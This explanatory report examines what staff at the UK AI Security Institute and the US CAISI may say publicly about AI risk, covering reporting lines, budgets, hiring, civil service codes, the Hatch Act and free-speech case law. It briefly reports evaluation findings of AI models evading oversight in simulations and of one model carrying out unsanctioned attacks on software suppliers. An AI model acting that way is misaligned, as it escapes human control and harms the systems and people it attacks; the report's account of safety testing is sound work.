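# Political neutrality and political direction at the UK and US government AI safety institutes

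## The two institutes and the people who work in them

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a small government body whose staff test the most advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. The American body also began in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

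Researchers at both institutes are government employees, which affects what they can say about the risks they study. British civil servants have a duty of impartiality, which requires them to serve governments of any party equally well and keep their political views out of their work. American federal scientists work under leaders chosen by each administration. Both institutes are also open to political direction, meaning that elected politicians or their appointees can set their priorities, wording or leadership. Government scientists in other fields work under similar conditions, but experts disagree sharply about how large the risks of AI are, and the governments that employ people to measure those risks also want the industry to grow.

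### What the institutes do

The institutes' core work is model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, often run before the developer releases the model. Testers choose tasks, run the model on them, score the results and compare them with those of earlier models or human experts. In one study, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models on cyber tasks. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by July 2026, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which the institute was then part of.

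Some of this research concerns misuse, such as how much AI can help with a cyber attack or how well a company's safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them. Other research concerns loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. The AI Security Institute lists work on whether systems reliably behave as intended, and on how to oversee a system that does not quite do so. It also tests whether models can carry out AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people or otherwise evade control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people using them.

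CAISI has similar tasks to UK AISI but fewer staff. Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a centre that manages voluntary testing agreements with leading AI companies, evaluates foreign models and, in theory, coordinates federal agencies on AI risk. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. The two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT 5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since its staff may report to companies and agencies in private.

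### Who can instruct them

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Rishi Sunak's government launched it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute tells job applicants that responsible action on AI needs technical expertise "in the heart of government". Legally, it has always been part of a ministry. Its website calls it a directorate, an internal division with no separate legal existence. It has a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and an advisory board that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but ministers have authority over it.

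Those ministers changed in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) and his government broke up DSIT. Responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) specified that responsibility went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the prime minister's staff at No. 10.

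The institute now sits there alongside an AI Taskforce, whose remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. The Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. Ollie Ilott, a civil servant, runs it day to day. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported the appointment. Neither government announcement mentions a separate reporting line for UK AISI.

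Ministers can publicly assign work to the institute. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave it a significant role in shaping technical standards and promised a first document that afternoon. Parliament has less influence over the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, complained to the institute's director on 7 September that the committee had asked in July for a meeting and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. Byrne could ask again, set a deadline and copy the letter to the minister.

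CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. An Associated Press story of 8 November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, calls it an independent division of the department. Its formal independence seems limited, because the head of NIST was then also the centre's acting director and answered to the commerce secretary, who answered to the president. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office as well. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration can rename or reorganise it without asking Congress.

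### Testing by consent

Neither institute is a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that giving it one would take legislation. The institute relies instead on access agreements with the major developers. Those agreements proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The same month, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer count on that access.

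The American arrangement has been voluntary under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Under Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute, and in September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The federal government also has binding powers, but the institute does not hold them. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days earlier, and its leader had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

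This dependence on companies makes it harder to judge whether politics limits what staff say. Testers who need a company's goodwill have a non-political reason to be discreet. If an institute says little about a particular model, the cause may be the terms of access, commercial confidentiality or security, which outsiders may find hard to distinguish from political caution.

### Money and headcount

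The British institute is much larger than the American one. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. Published figures for the American institute differ, mostly because they count different things. In the summer of 2026, Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, which included $10 million appropriated by Congress and half of a $10 million federal technology fund loan that was spread over two years. By that count, UK AISI had almost six times as much money. The November story on ABC News counted only the annual $10 million and put it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million, so the two accounts agree about UK AISI and differ over whether to include the loan.

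Headcounts are less precise. DSIT reported that UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in July 2026, and Narayan gave the same figure in October. That figure excludes policy, operations and strategy staff. Transformer did not give a headcount for either institute but reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI's workforce is in the dozens. With so few people, the departure of one or two specialists can end a line of work, so a fall in output doesn't necessarily mean that anyone ordered it.

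### How staff get their jobs

British civil servants normally enter through fair and open competition, but many of UK AISI's specialists did not. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, explains why in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute told the Commission that the people it wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their field and were used to starting work about a week after applying. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. Departments can use such exceptions to bring in scarce skills for a fixed period.

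The Commission and the institute then piloted "Class Approvals", which let UK AISI hire a small number of people without seeking permission for each one, within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Selection had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, expanded the pilot and raised the department's overall allowance of exceptions. It publishes every exception it approves at the senior grade of Pay Band 2 and above. Nothing in its account suggests that people hired this way follow looser rules of conduct than other civil servants.

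The terms are unusual for a ministry. Technical staff receive a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary, and the institute can sponsor visas for almost any nationality, whereas applicants for other posts must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Some jobs require security vetting. The AI Security Institute also advertises opportunities to publish and to collaborate with outsiders, which matter to researchers whose careers depend on a public record. A fixed term could make staff more candid if they expect to return to a well-paid industry and so have less to lose, or more careful if they hope for an extension. The hiring records cannot show which effect is stronger.

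CAISI's researchers are career federal employees who keep their jobs when the president changes, but each administration picks their leaders. Two people told Transformer that testing continued after Trump replaced Biden. The director, however, changed repeatedly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April 2026 before the White House intervened. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, which left the head of NIST in charge.

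UK AISI has also had turnover, though it has been less turbulent. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026 and shared the title with Nate Burnikell by the end of November, according to the heading of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). For a time, Jade Leung helped run the institute's research as its chief technology officer and at the same time advised the prime minister on AI. Leung gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

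### Findings, forecasts and recommendations

Staff at either institute can make quite different kinds of statement about the same danger. Suppose, to invent a case, that testers build 40 simulated company networks, each with a hidden flaw, and tell a new AI model to break in. The model takes full control of 12 of them without human help, where last year's model managed 3. The testers could then write any of these sentences:

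- Finding: the model took over 12 of the 40 test networks unaided.
- Forecast: within a year, criminals with little skill will probably be able to use such models to shut down hospitals.
- Recommendation: the government should bar the release of such models until hospitals have repaired their systems.

Anyone with the same model and the same networks can check the finding. The forecast also depends on assumptions about how closely the simulations resemble a real hospital's defences, who will get hold of the model and how fast defenders will respond, so competent people can accept the finding but dispute the forecast. The recommendation adds a judgement about costs and who should bear them, which is for elected politicians to make in both countries.

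A restriction may therefore apply to only one kind of statement. A department could let its testers publish the count of networks but remove the sentence about hospitals, or it could allow both and leave the decision on a ban to ministers. The second approach is the ordinary division of labour between officials and politicians, and few people would call it censorship. Political direction can also affect findings through the choice of tests, which determines which findings will exist. Limits on forecasts would especially affect work on loss of control. A test can show that a model evades oversight in a simulation, but whether future systems will do so outside one, and whether people could then stop them, can only be forecast.

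### Main dates, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US | The Biden administration sets up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST |
| November 2023 | UK | Sunak's government launches the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley Park |
| July 2024 | UK | Labour wins the general election and Keir Starmer becomes prime minister |
| January 2025 | US | Donald Trump returns to the presidency |
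| 14 February 2025 | UK | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US | The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| September 2025 | UK | Adam Beaumont becomes interim director |
| April 2026 | US | Collin Burns becomes director and loses the post within days; Chris Fall follows |
| July 2026 | UK | Andy Burnham becomes prime minister; the institute moves from DSIT to the Cabinet Office |
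| By 7 September 2026 | UK | Henry de Zoete is director |
| End of September 2026 | UK | Jade Leung moves from chief technology officer to vice-chair |
| By October 2026 | US | The centre takes the name CAISSI |
| By 8 November 2026 | US | Fall has resigned and the head of NIST is acting director |
| By 30 November 2026 | UK | De Zoete and Nate Burnikell are both directors |

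## What British civil servants at the institute may say

British officials may tell ministers almost anything about AI risk that the evidence supports, but they need permission to say most of it in public. The rules come from an Act of Parliament, two codes of conduct and guidance, some of it unpublished. They apply to UK AISI's researchers as they do to other civil servants, even if the researchers were recruited through exceptional hiring. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert that was online in November 2026, refers applicants to the Civil Service Code.

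### The Act and the Civil Service Code

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to have a code for civil servants and sets its minimum content. The Institute for Government, a think tank, explains that officials must serve the administration of the day, whatever its politics, with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, need not be objective or impartial. Ministers can add to the code but would need new legislation to drop any of the four values for ordinary officials.

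*The Civil Service code* (2015), the current text, defines four values. Integrity means putting public service above personal interests, honesty means being truthful and open, and objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence. Impartiality includes acting on the merits of the case and serving every party equally. The Code forms part of every civil servant's contract.

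Several duties in the Civil Service Code protect a researcher who brings ministers bad news. Officials must present facts and options accurately and take due account of expert advice. They must not ignore inconvenient facts, or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or anyone else. If a minister was about to announce a partnership with an AI company, and a manager told a UK AISI tester to leave a test result that reveals a danger out of the briefing, the manager would be breaking the Code. The tester would also break it by complying.

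Once ministers have decided on a policy, the same document bars officials from frustrating it by refusing or failing to act. The tester must therefore report the result and, if ministers go ahead anyway, help carry out their decision. Officials must also act in a way that keeps the confidence of current ministers and would let them work equally well with a future government.

These duties of candour mostly concern advice inside government. The Code requires officials to handle information as openly as possible within the law, but it also forbids them to disclose official information without authority. A researcher who thinks the public ought to know about a risk has no right under the Code to tell them.

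### Clearance, politics and Parliament

The *Civil Service Management Code* (2016) sets out the detailed restrictions, which departments must write into their staff's terms. Civil servants must get clearance before they publish, broadcast or publicly discuss anything that draws on official information or experience. The relevant minister should authorise contact with the media, unless the department has agreed a standing permission for particular posts or subjects. Even with clearance, officials must comment with moderation and avoid personal attacks.

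The word "experience" makes the clearance rule very broad for specialists. An official in the transport ministry can write about AI on a personal blog without drawing on experience from the job, but someone who tests AI models all day can hardly do so, even in an article that contains no confidential information. Under the Management Code, researchers who publish in learned journals or conference proceedings don't need their head of department's approval for the copyright arrangements, but they still need clearance for the content.

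Separate rules cover political activity, which includes working for a party, speaking in public on "matters of national political controversy" and expressing views on them in letters to the press, books, articles or leaflets. Senior civil servants and those in the grades just below may not do any of this. Most other office staff need permission, which a department should normally refuse only to people in sensitive posts, such as those who advise ministers closely, work on national security or regularly speak for the government to companies. Many UK AISI jobs would probably count as sensitive. The institute's job advert lists pay levels from 3 to 7 but no civil service grades, so outsiders cannot tell from it which researchers face the complete ban.

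Officials without permission must also keep "a proper reticence" on political controversies. They must not comment at all on controversial matters for which their own ministers are responsible. These rules predate social media, and the list of political activities does not mention it. However, the clearance rule applies to "any public statement" that draws on official experience, which would cover a post on X as well as a newspaper article.

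Officials also answer to ministers when they give evidence to parliamentary committees. *The Civil Service* (Torrance, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the service as accountable to ministers. Under the Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, officials give evidence to select committees on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. A UK AISI director could explain a test result or the government's policy to MPs, but would not be there to give a personal opinion on whether the policy was adequate. Officials must not knowingly mislead Parliament, so the director could refer an awkward question to the minister but could not answer it falsely.

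### The 2025 limits on public events

By early June 2025 the government had tightened these rules through an internal instruction. White, the director of the Institute for Government, and Thomas, the head of its civil service programme, reported that the No. 10 communications team had banned officials from speaking at events with question-and-answer sessions. The ban also covered events where organisers expected journalists, according to Civil Service World's *Former top civil servants sign letter urging ministers to withdraw guidance*. White and Thomas wrote that the ban applied to any official, while Civil Service World mentioned only middle-ranking and senior ones.

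Georgia Gould, then a Cabinet Office minister, described the guidance as informal in a written answer to Parliament and said there were no plans to publish it (Gould, 2025, *Civil Servants*). She also presented it as a continuation of existing practice, saying the government had approved officials' public activity case by case for several years.

Chris Wormald, then cabinet secretary, confirmed that scientific and medical experts could continue their public and media engagements despite the restrictions, as could officials whose organisations operate independently of ministers. *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* (Markson, 2025) reports this and a further clarification in October 2025 from Nick Thomas-Symonds, the minister for the Cabinet Office. Officials could meet outside groups and speak to people in their sector, but might need extra approval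 where the media were likely to attend. Ministers were to remain the government's main voice.

UK AISI's researchers look like scientific experts in the ordinary sense, so the exemption probably covered them. It is less clear whether the exemption covered the institute's policy and strategy staff, who work on the same risks. The older duty to clear material in advance remained, so a researcher could accept a conference invitation and still need approval for the talk.

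### The pre-election period

The rules become stricter during election campaigns. For the general election of 4 July 2024, the pre-election period began on 25 May. Under the *General election guidance 2024* (2024), officials had to turn down events where they might face questions about future policy or matters of public controversy. Departments could still issue routine factual publications, but had to stop updating blogs and social media accounts that commented on government policy. The guidance warned that even completely impartial material could attract criticism during a campaign.

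Statisticians could publish regular releases that they had announced in advance. Any other statistical release was allowed only in exceptional circumstances and with the approval of the National Statistician, and officials had to limit their commentary to "the most basic factual clarification". Departments were to postpone or abandon one-off research that might cause controversy. The same principles applied to social research and "other government analytical services", a phrase that could include model evaluation. Evaluations often follow a company's release schedule, which makes it hard to announce their publication in advance.

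UK AISI published nothing on its blog during the campaign. Its index lists two posts on 20 May 2024, a progress report and a set of test results. The next post, on 23 August, was about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The longest gap between posts earlier that year was less than five weeks. The pre-election rules can explain part of the longer gap, but it continued for seven weeks after polling day. New ministers may have wanted time to decide what the institute should do, or the staff may have had nothing ready. The blog index also wouldn't include any papers that researchers posted elsewhere.

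Scientists outside government are free to speak during an election campaign, though some have been told otherwise. In a letter to the Science Media Centre, which helps journalists find scientific experts, the then cabinet secretary, Jeremy Heywood (2017), wrote that the rules had never been about restricting independent academics. Staff of public bodies, by contrast, should not comment on politically controversial matters or volunteer contributions to high-profile debates. The version of the rules that Fox (2024) sent to researchers in *pre election period* also left academics who held public appointments free to comment. That should protect university scientists who advise UK AISI, although ministers can still dismiss an adviser, as they did with the drugs expert David Nutt in 2009.

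### A test result, a probability and a call to pause

In the invented test described earlier, an AI model took over 12 of 40 simulated company networks. The researcher who ran the test wants, first, to publish the result. It is official information, so the researcher needs clearance under the *Civil Service Management Code*. If an AI company supplied the model in confidence, the researcher also needs authority to reveal what that company disclosed. Neither code makes a finding improper just because it is alarming, and UK AISI regularly publishes alarming findings. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

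Departments have discretion over clearance because the Management Code sets no deadline for a decision and does not list acceptable reasons for refusal. A department could approve every paper within a day or hold papers back for months and still comply with it. But the department could not make a researcher publish a false number, because the Civil Service Code forbids officials to knowingly mislead people.

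Next, the researcher wants to write that there is a 10% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2040. Neither code mentions forecasts. The researcher again needs clearance, since the estimate draws on official experience, but it is harder to tell whether the estimate counts as comment on a political controversy. One manager might treat it as a scientific judgement, like a flood forecast. Another might see it as criticism of ministers who are promoting AI, and tell the researcher to avoid the subject. The codes' wording supports either reading, and the answer could change if the political parties began to argue about the number.

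The same estimate is much easier to defend inside government. If ministers ask about the risk and the researcher has good evidence for the estimate, the Code's duty to give accurate advice favours including it, with its uncertainties. Under the Management Code, civil servants acting in their official capacity may not take part in surveys about attitudes to political or policy matters, even anonymous ones. A survey of AI experts that asked only for the probability of catastrophe might be acceptable, but one that also asked whether governments should halt AI development would not be. Published surveys of expert opinion may therefore leave out some of the people who have tested the most models.

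Last, the researcher wants to call publicly for a pause in AI development. Under the Management Code, officials must not comment on controversial matters within their own ministers' responsibility, and a pause is such a matter if the government opposes it. The call is probably also political activity, which a senior researcher may not undertake and a junior one may undertake only with permission. These rules apply outside working hours too, so they would still bind the researcher when writing as a private citizen. The researcher could still recommend a pause to ministers in private, setting out the evidence and the other options.

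The institute does publish some recommendations with ministers' approval. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently needed, on the same day that the AI minister gave it a role in shaping standards. It could publish a call for a pause in the same way if ministers agreed. Their agreement matters far more for such a call than for the test result, which the department can publish without taking a position on what should follow.

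### Routes for dissent

A civil servant who receives an improper instruction should first go to a line manager or to one of the "nominated officers" the department appoints to advise on the Civil Service Code. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the official can complain to the Civil Service Commission, which also considers complaints made to it directly. The Commission's *Updated Civil Service Code Complaints Guidance* (2025) covers who may complain, what falls within its remit and how an investigation can end. The department must make sure that nobody suffers for raising a concern.

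This procedure covers only breaches of the Code, so it excludes many of the disputes likely to arise over AI risk. A tester whose manager changed the reported number of successful attacks from 12 to 3 would have an obvious complaint. One whose manager delayed the paper, or cut the forecast from it, would have to show that the decision broke a specific duty, such as honesty or openness, and the manager could reply that clearing publications is part of the job. An official who only thinks the government's AI policy is reckless has no grounds for complaint under this procedure. Under the Code, officials must resign if they have used the procedures without success and feel unable to carry out their instructions.

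The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a whistleblowing law, also protects workers from dismissal and other retaliation when they reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including threats to health and safety. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than disclosures to an employer or an official regulator. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Acts. A researcher who reported a specific danger that managers had concealed might be protected. Leaking that ministers had rejected advice to pause AI development would be much riskier, since ministers are entitled to reject advice.

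Civil servants may soon also have a legal duty to be candid with the public. In July 2026 MPs approved the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, which would require public authorities and officials to act with "candour, transparency and frankness". *Duty of candour* (Markson, 2026) reports that the bill would also make misleading the public an offence. The bill was still in the House of Lords in the autumn, and UK Parliament's page for it shows a version dated 21 October. The new offence would not by itself give a researcher permission to publish.

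### After leaving

Resignation ends some of these restrictions but not others. Former officials must keep official information confidential indefinitely, and the Official Secrets Acts still apply to them. Anyone who plans a memoir of government service needs permission from the head of their old department and the head of the civil service before agreeing to publish it. But former officials no longer have a duty to ministers to hold back their political views. A researcher who could not call for a pause in AI development while in post can do so after resigning, provided that the argument does not disclose confidential test results or advice.

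Civil servants who take new jobs must also follow the Business Appointment Rules in the *Civil Service Management Code*. The rules apply for two years after they leave to senior civil servants and normally for one year to others, including people on fixed-term contracts. Below the top ranks, leavers must apply for approval only in certain circumstances, such as when they have dealt officially with the new employer or seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. Testers who have handled unreleased models from several companies would often have to apply if they joined an AI developer. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has advised on how the rules apply to the most senior leavers and audited how departments apply them to others.

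Approval for a new job can come with a waiting period, a ban on lobbying the government for the new employer, or both. Lobbying here means communicating with ministers or officials to influence a decision in one's own interests or the employer's. Giving an interview about AI risk would not normally count, so a former tester who joined a campaign group could be banned from pressing ministers for a pause in AI development but still be free to argue for one on television.

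### Arguments for and against the restrictions

The main argument for the rules is that ministers of any party must be able to trust the people who advise them. UK AISI has worked for Conservative and Labour governments and for three prime ministers. If its senior staff had campaigned for a pause before the 2024 election, incoming ministers who disagreed might have dismissed its evaluations as advocacy. Confidentiality can also make advice more candid, because officials can describe a worst case without expecting to see it in a newspaper. By convention, a new government does not normally see the advice officials gave to ministers of another party, so a blunt forecast is unlikely to harm an official's standing with the next government.

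Critics accept much of this but think the rules keep too much expertise from the public. In March 2015, ministers amended the Code to require authorisation for media contact, and organisations representing science writers and press officers soon asked them to reconsider. Physics Today's *New UK policy regarding the media raises concerns for scientists* (2015) quoted an open letter in which they argued that the requirement would harm public understanding of science. Former senior officials made a broader case against the 2025 limits on events, writing that officials make better policy when they hear directly from businesses, charities and academics, and should be able to explain the government's work to them.

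Even defenders of the pre-election rules disagree about how they should apply to scientists employed by the state. Fiona Fox, of the Science Media Centre, called the restrictions on government staff "totally sensible" and objected only to their spread to universities. Sarah Main, as director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, argued that expert comment from "public servant scientists" could count as essential business that was neither high-profile nor politically controversial. Her argument would be plausible for an explanation of how a cyber test works, but harder to maintain for an estimate of the chance of human extinction, which would make headlines in any campaign.

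Vague rules can also restrict people they were never meant to cover. Fox said that for years university scientists were told they could not speak to the media before elections, although the Cabinet Office had never intended this. Sue Gray, then in charge of the guidance, blamed "guidance on guidance", in which institutions added their own cautious interpretations. If that happened to academics, who were outside the rules, it could easily happen to a UK AISI researcher wondering whether a forecast counts as political controversy. If researchers censored themselves in this way, there would be no record of a refusal.

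The argument from trust is strongest for recommendations. A minister can work with an adviser who has published an unwelcome test result, but working with one who has publicly demanded the opposite policy is much harder. The Code already expects officials to report unwelcome results internally. Forecasts are the most difficult category because the public has few other well-informed sources for them. Company employees have commercial interests and their own confidentiality duties, and most academics cannot test models before release.

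Ministers could allow more room for forecasts without a new Act. The *Civil Service Management Code* already lets them give standing permission for media contact for particular posts or subjects. They could use this to let UK AISI's scientists discuss published evaluations and what these imply about future risks. The Civil Service Code may also change. In *Civil Servants*, Thomas-Symonds (2026) told Parliament in June that the cabinet secretary intended to refresh it, but did not answer a question about the timetable or whether other parties would have a say.

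## What American federal employees at the institute may say

American federal employees may say many things in their own time that British officials may not. The rules come from an election law, the Constitution, Commerce Department orders and laws on dismissal. CAISI's researchers must comply with all of them, so a statement acceptable under one can still cause trouble under another.

### The Hatch Act

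The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts partisan activity, meaning activity aimed at the success or failure of a political party, a partisan group or a candidate for partisan office. Federal employees may not engage in it on duty or in a federal building. They may never run for partisan office or use their official authority to affect an election. Most may campaign for a candidate when off duty, but career members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top management tier, may not.

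These rules do not cover scientific opinion. A CAISI tester could, without breaking the Act, tell a conference that AI models are getting better at evading oversight, even if the White House had just denied it. The Act would prohibit a tester on duty from urging the audience to vote against the president's party. It also preserves employees' right to express opinions on political subjects, such as a pause in AI development. Calling for a pause is not partisan activity unless the speaker ties it to a party or candidate.

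### What the Constitution protects

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish people, including its own employees, for what they say. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whose school board had dismissed him for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Court weighed the teacher's interest in commenting as a citizen on matters of public concern against the government's interest, as an employer, in running an efficient service.

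*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) excluded a large class of speech from that test. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo questioning the accuracy of a search warrant application and alleged that his superiors retaliated. The Court held, five to four, that employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for that speech. *Lane v. Franks* (2014) added that speech does not lose protection merely because it concerns information the employee learned at work.

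If CAISI disciplined a researcher for a public statement, a court would therefore ask:

1. Did the researcher make the statement as part of the job? If so, the claim fails.
2. If not, did it concern a public matter rather than a private workplace grievance? If it was only a grievance, the claim normally fails.
3. If it was a public matter, did the value of the speech outweigh the disruption it caused or was likely to cause?

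*United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) sets the test for rules that restrict federal employees' speech in advance. Congress had banned federal employees from taking fees for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work. Those who sued included a mail handler who lectured on Quakerism and a government microbiologist who reviewed dance. The Court ruled for them, holding that when a rule deters many employees before they speak, the government must show that the harm it fears is real and outweighs the interests of those employees and their potential audiences. A ban on CAISI staff discussing AI risk in their own time would have to pass this stricter test.

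Federal employees who are punished for protected speech cannot always sue for damages. In *Bush v. Lucas* (1983), NASA had demoted an engineer who criticised the agency on television. The Supreme Court refused to let him sue for damages because Congress had already created a system of civil service appeals. Federal employees' free speech therefore depends heavily on those appeals, which the Trump administration has since taken away from some policy staff.

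### Who clears a paper

Most of what CAISI publishes is official speech, which *Garcetti* leaves largely to the employer's own rules. The Department of Commerce sets out its rules in *Public Communications* (2008), an order also known as DAO 219-1. The order gives employees the most freedom in a "Fundamental Research Communication", which presents scientific or engineering research of a kind scientists ordinarily publish. The head of NIST or a delegate must approve written material in advance. NIST has long used editorial review boards of its own staff for much of this reviewing. Its procedures must not allow refusals based on the policy, budget or management implications of the research.

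Once they have that approval, researchers can discuss the work with journalists. Public affairs staff may help with presentation but may not alter the substance. Researchers can also draw their own scientific conclusions from research related to their jobs. They must make clear that a conclusion is their own if the public could mistake it for the department's view.

A paper no longer counts as fundamental research if it contains proprietary or classified information, or if it deals with policy, budget or management. The first could easily happen when a company supplies an unreleased model in confidence, and a single sentence recommending export controls could be enough for the second. The paper then becomes an "Official Communication", and any version meant for the media also needs approval from public affairs. Only designated spokespeople may speak officially about policy.

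If NIST rejects a research paper, the researcher can appeal to NIST's senior career employee, who should rule within two business days. The department requires the original decision to be timely but set no fixed deadline for it. The appeal procedure covers decisions on individual communications, so it offers little help against a general halt such as the 2026 order to stop publishing.

### Personal views

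DAO 219-1 has a separate procedure for what employees write or say in their own time about subjects related to their work. They must give notice and submit written material for a review of at most 14 days, which is a firmer deadline than the one for reviewing official research papers. Reviewers look for restricted information, breaches of ethics rules, and wording that could make the employee's views look like the department's, but the order does not list disagreement with the administration among the things to check.

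Staff may not use working hours, government equipment or colleagues on duty for such work, and they must add a disclaimer if readers could take it for the department's position. If a reporter calls unexpectedly and there is no time to give notice, the employee can speak to them and report the conversation afterwards.

A new nondisclosure agreement could narrow this freedom. In the spring of 2026, the administration announced plans for all federal workers to sign an agreement covering "confidential" information. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, received more than 30,000 comments. Critics argued that the plan would violate the First Amendment and discourage whistleblowers (Wagner, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*, 2026). OPM finalized the agreement in December (Government Executive, *OPM finalizes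 NDA, albeit with concessions*, 2026). Its effect on AI researchers will depend on how broadly managers interpret "confidential".

### Scientific integrity and "Gold Standard Science"

A scientific-integrity policy is an agency's written rules against political interference in research and its publication. It should be the main protection for a researcher with an unwelcome finding. Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, changed these policies across government. The order required agencies to return to the policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Joe Biden took office, until they issued new ones, as the Department of the Interior explained in *2024 National Tribal Consultation DOI Scientific Integrity Policy*.

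The order requires federal science to be reproducible, falsifiable, and open about error and uncertainty, among other standards. It also discourages agencies from basing decisions on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. Each agency's head chooses a senior appointee to oversee cases of alleged violations. Many scientists who criticised the order accepted the standards but objected to political appointees enforcing them.

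The Department of Commerce sent the White House its *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) in August 2025. A year later it replaced its integrity policy with *Scientific Integrity* (2026), which leaves DAO 219-1 in force. NIST may have its own policy, but it must not conflict with the department's or with the executive order. The new departmental policy defines scientific integrity as professional practice, ethical behaviour, honesty, objectivity and transparency. This definition leaves out protection from inappropriate influence, which a government-wide definition from 2023 included.

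The 2026 policy still prohibits falsification, which includes changing or omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. The policy covers political appointees as well as scientists, and it counts forecasting as a scientific activity. Where an agency has no procedure of its own, the department's scientific integrity officer has 14 days to assess a complaint. If the complaint warrants investigation, a committee of five employees has up to 120 days to complete it. The officer, whom the commerce secretary designates, makes the final determination and reports to the deputy secretary. Complaints about people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general, the department's internal watchdog.

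### How easily the government can remove staff

New career employees have the least security. They normally serve a probationary or trial period of one or two years, during which they have few rights of appeal. Under an April 2025 executive order, their employment ends when that period does unless the agency certifies that keeping them would serve the public interest. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that OPM's mass firing of probationary employees was unlawful, according to the case list of AFGE, the largest federal employees' union. The government appealed, and the appeals court heard the case in August 2026.

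Political appointees can lose their posts at any time. They include the director of NIST, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

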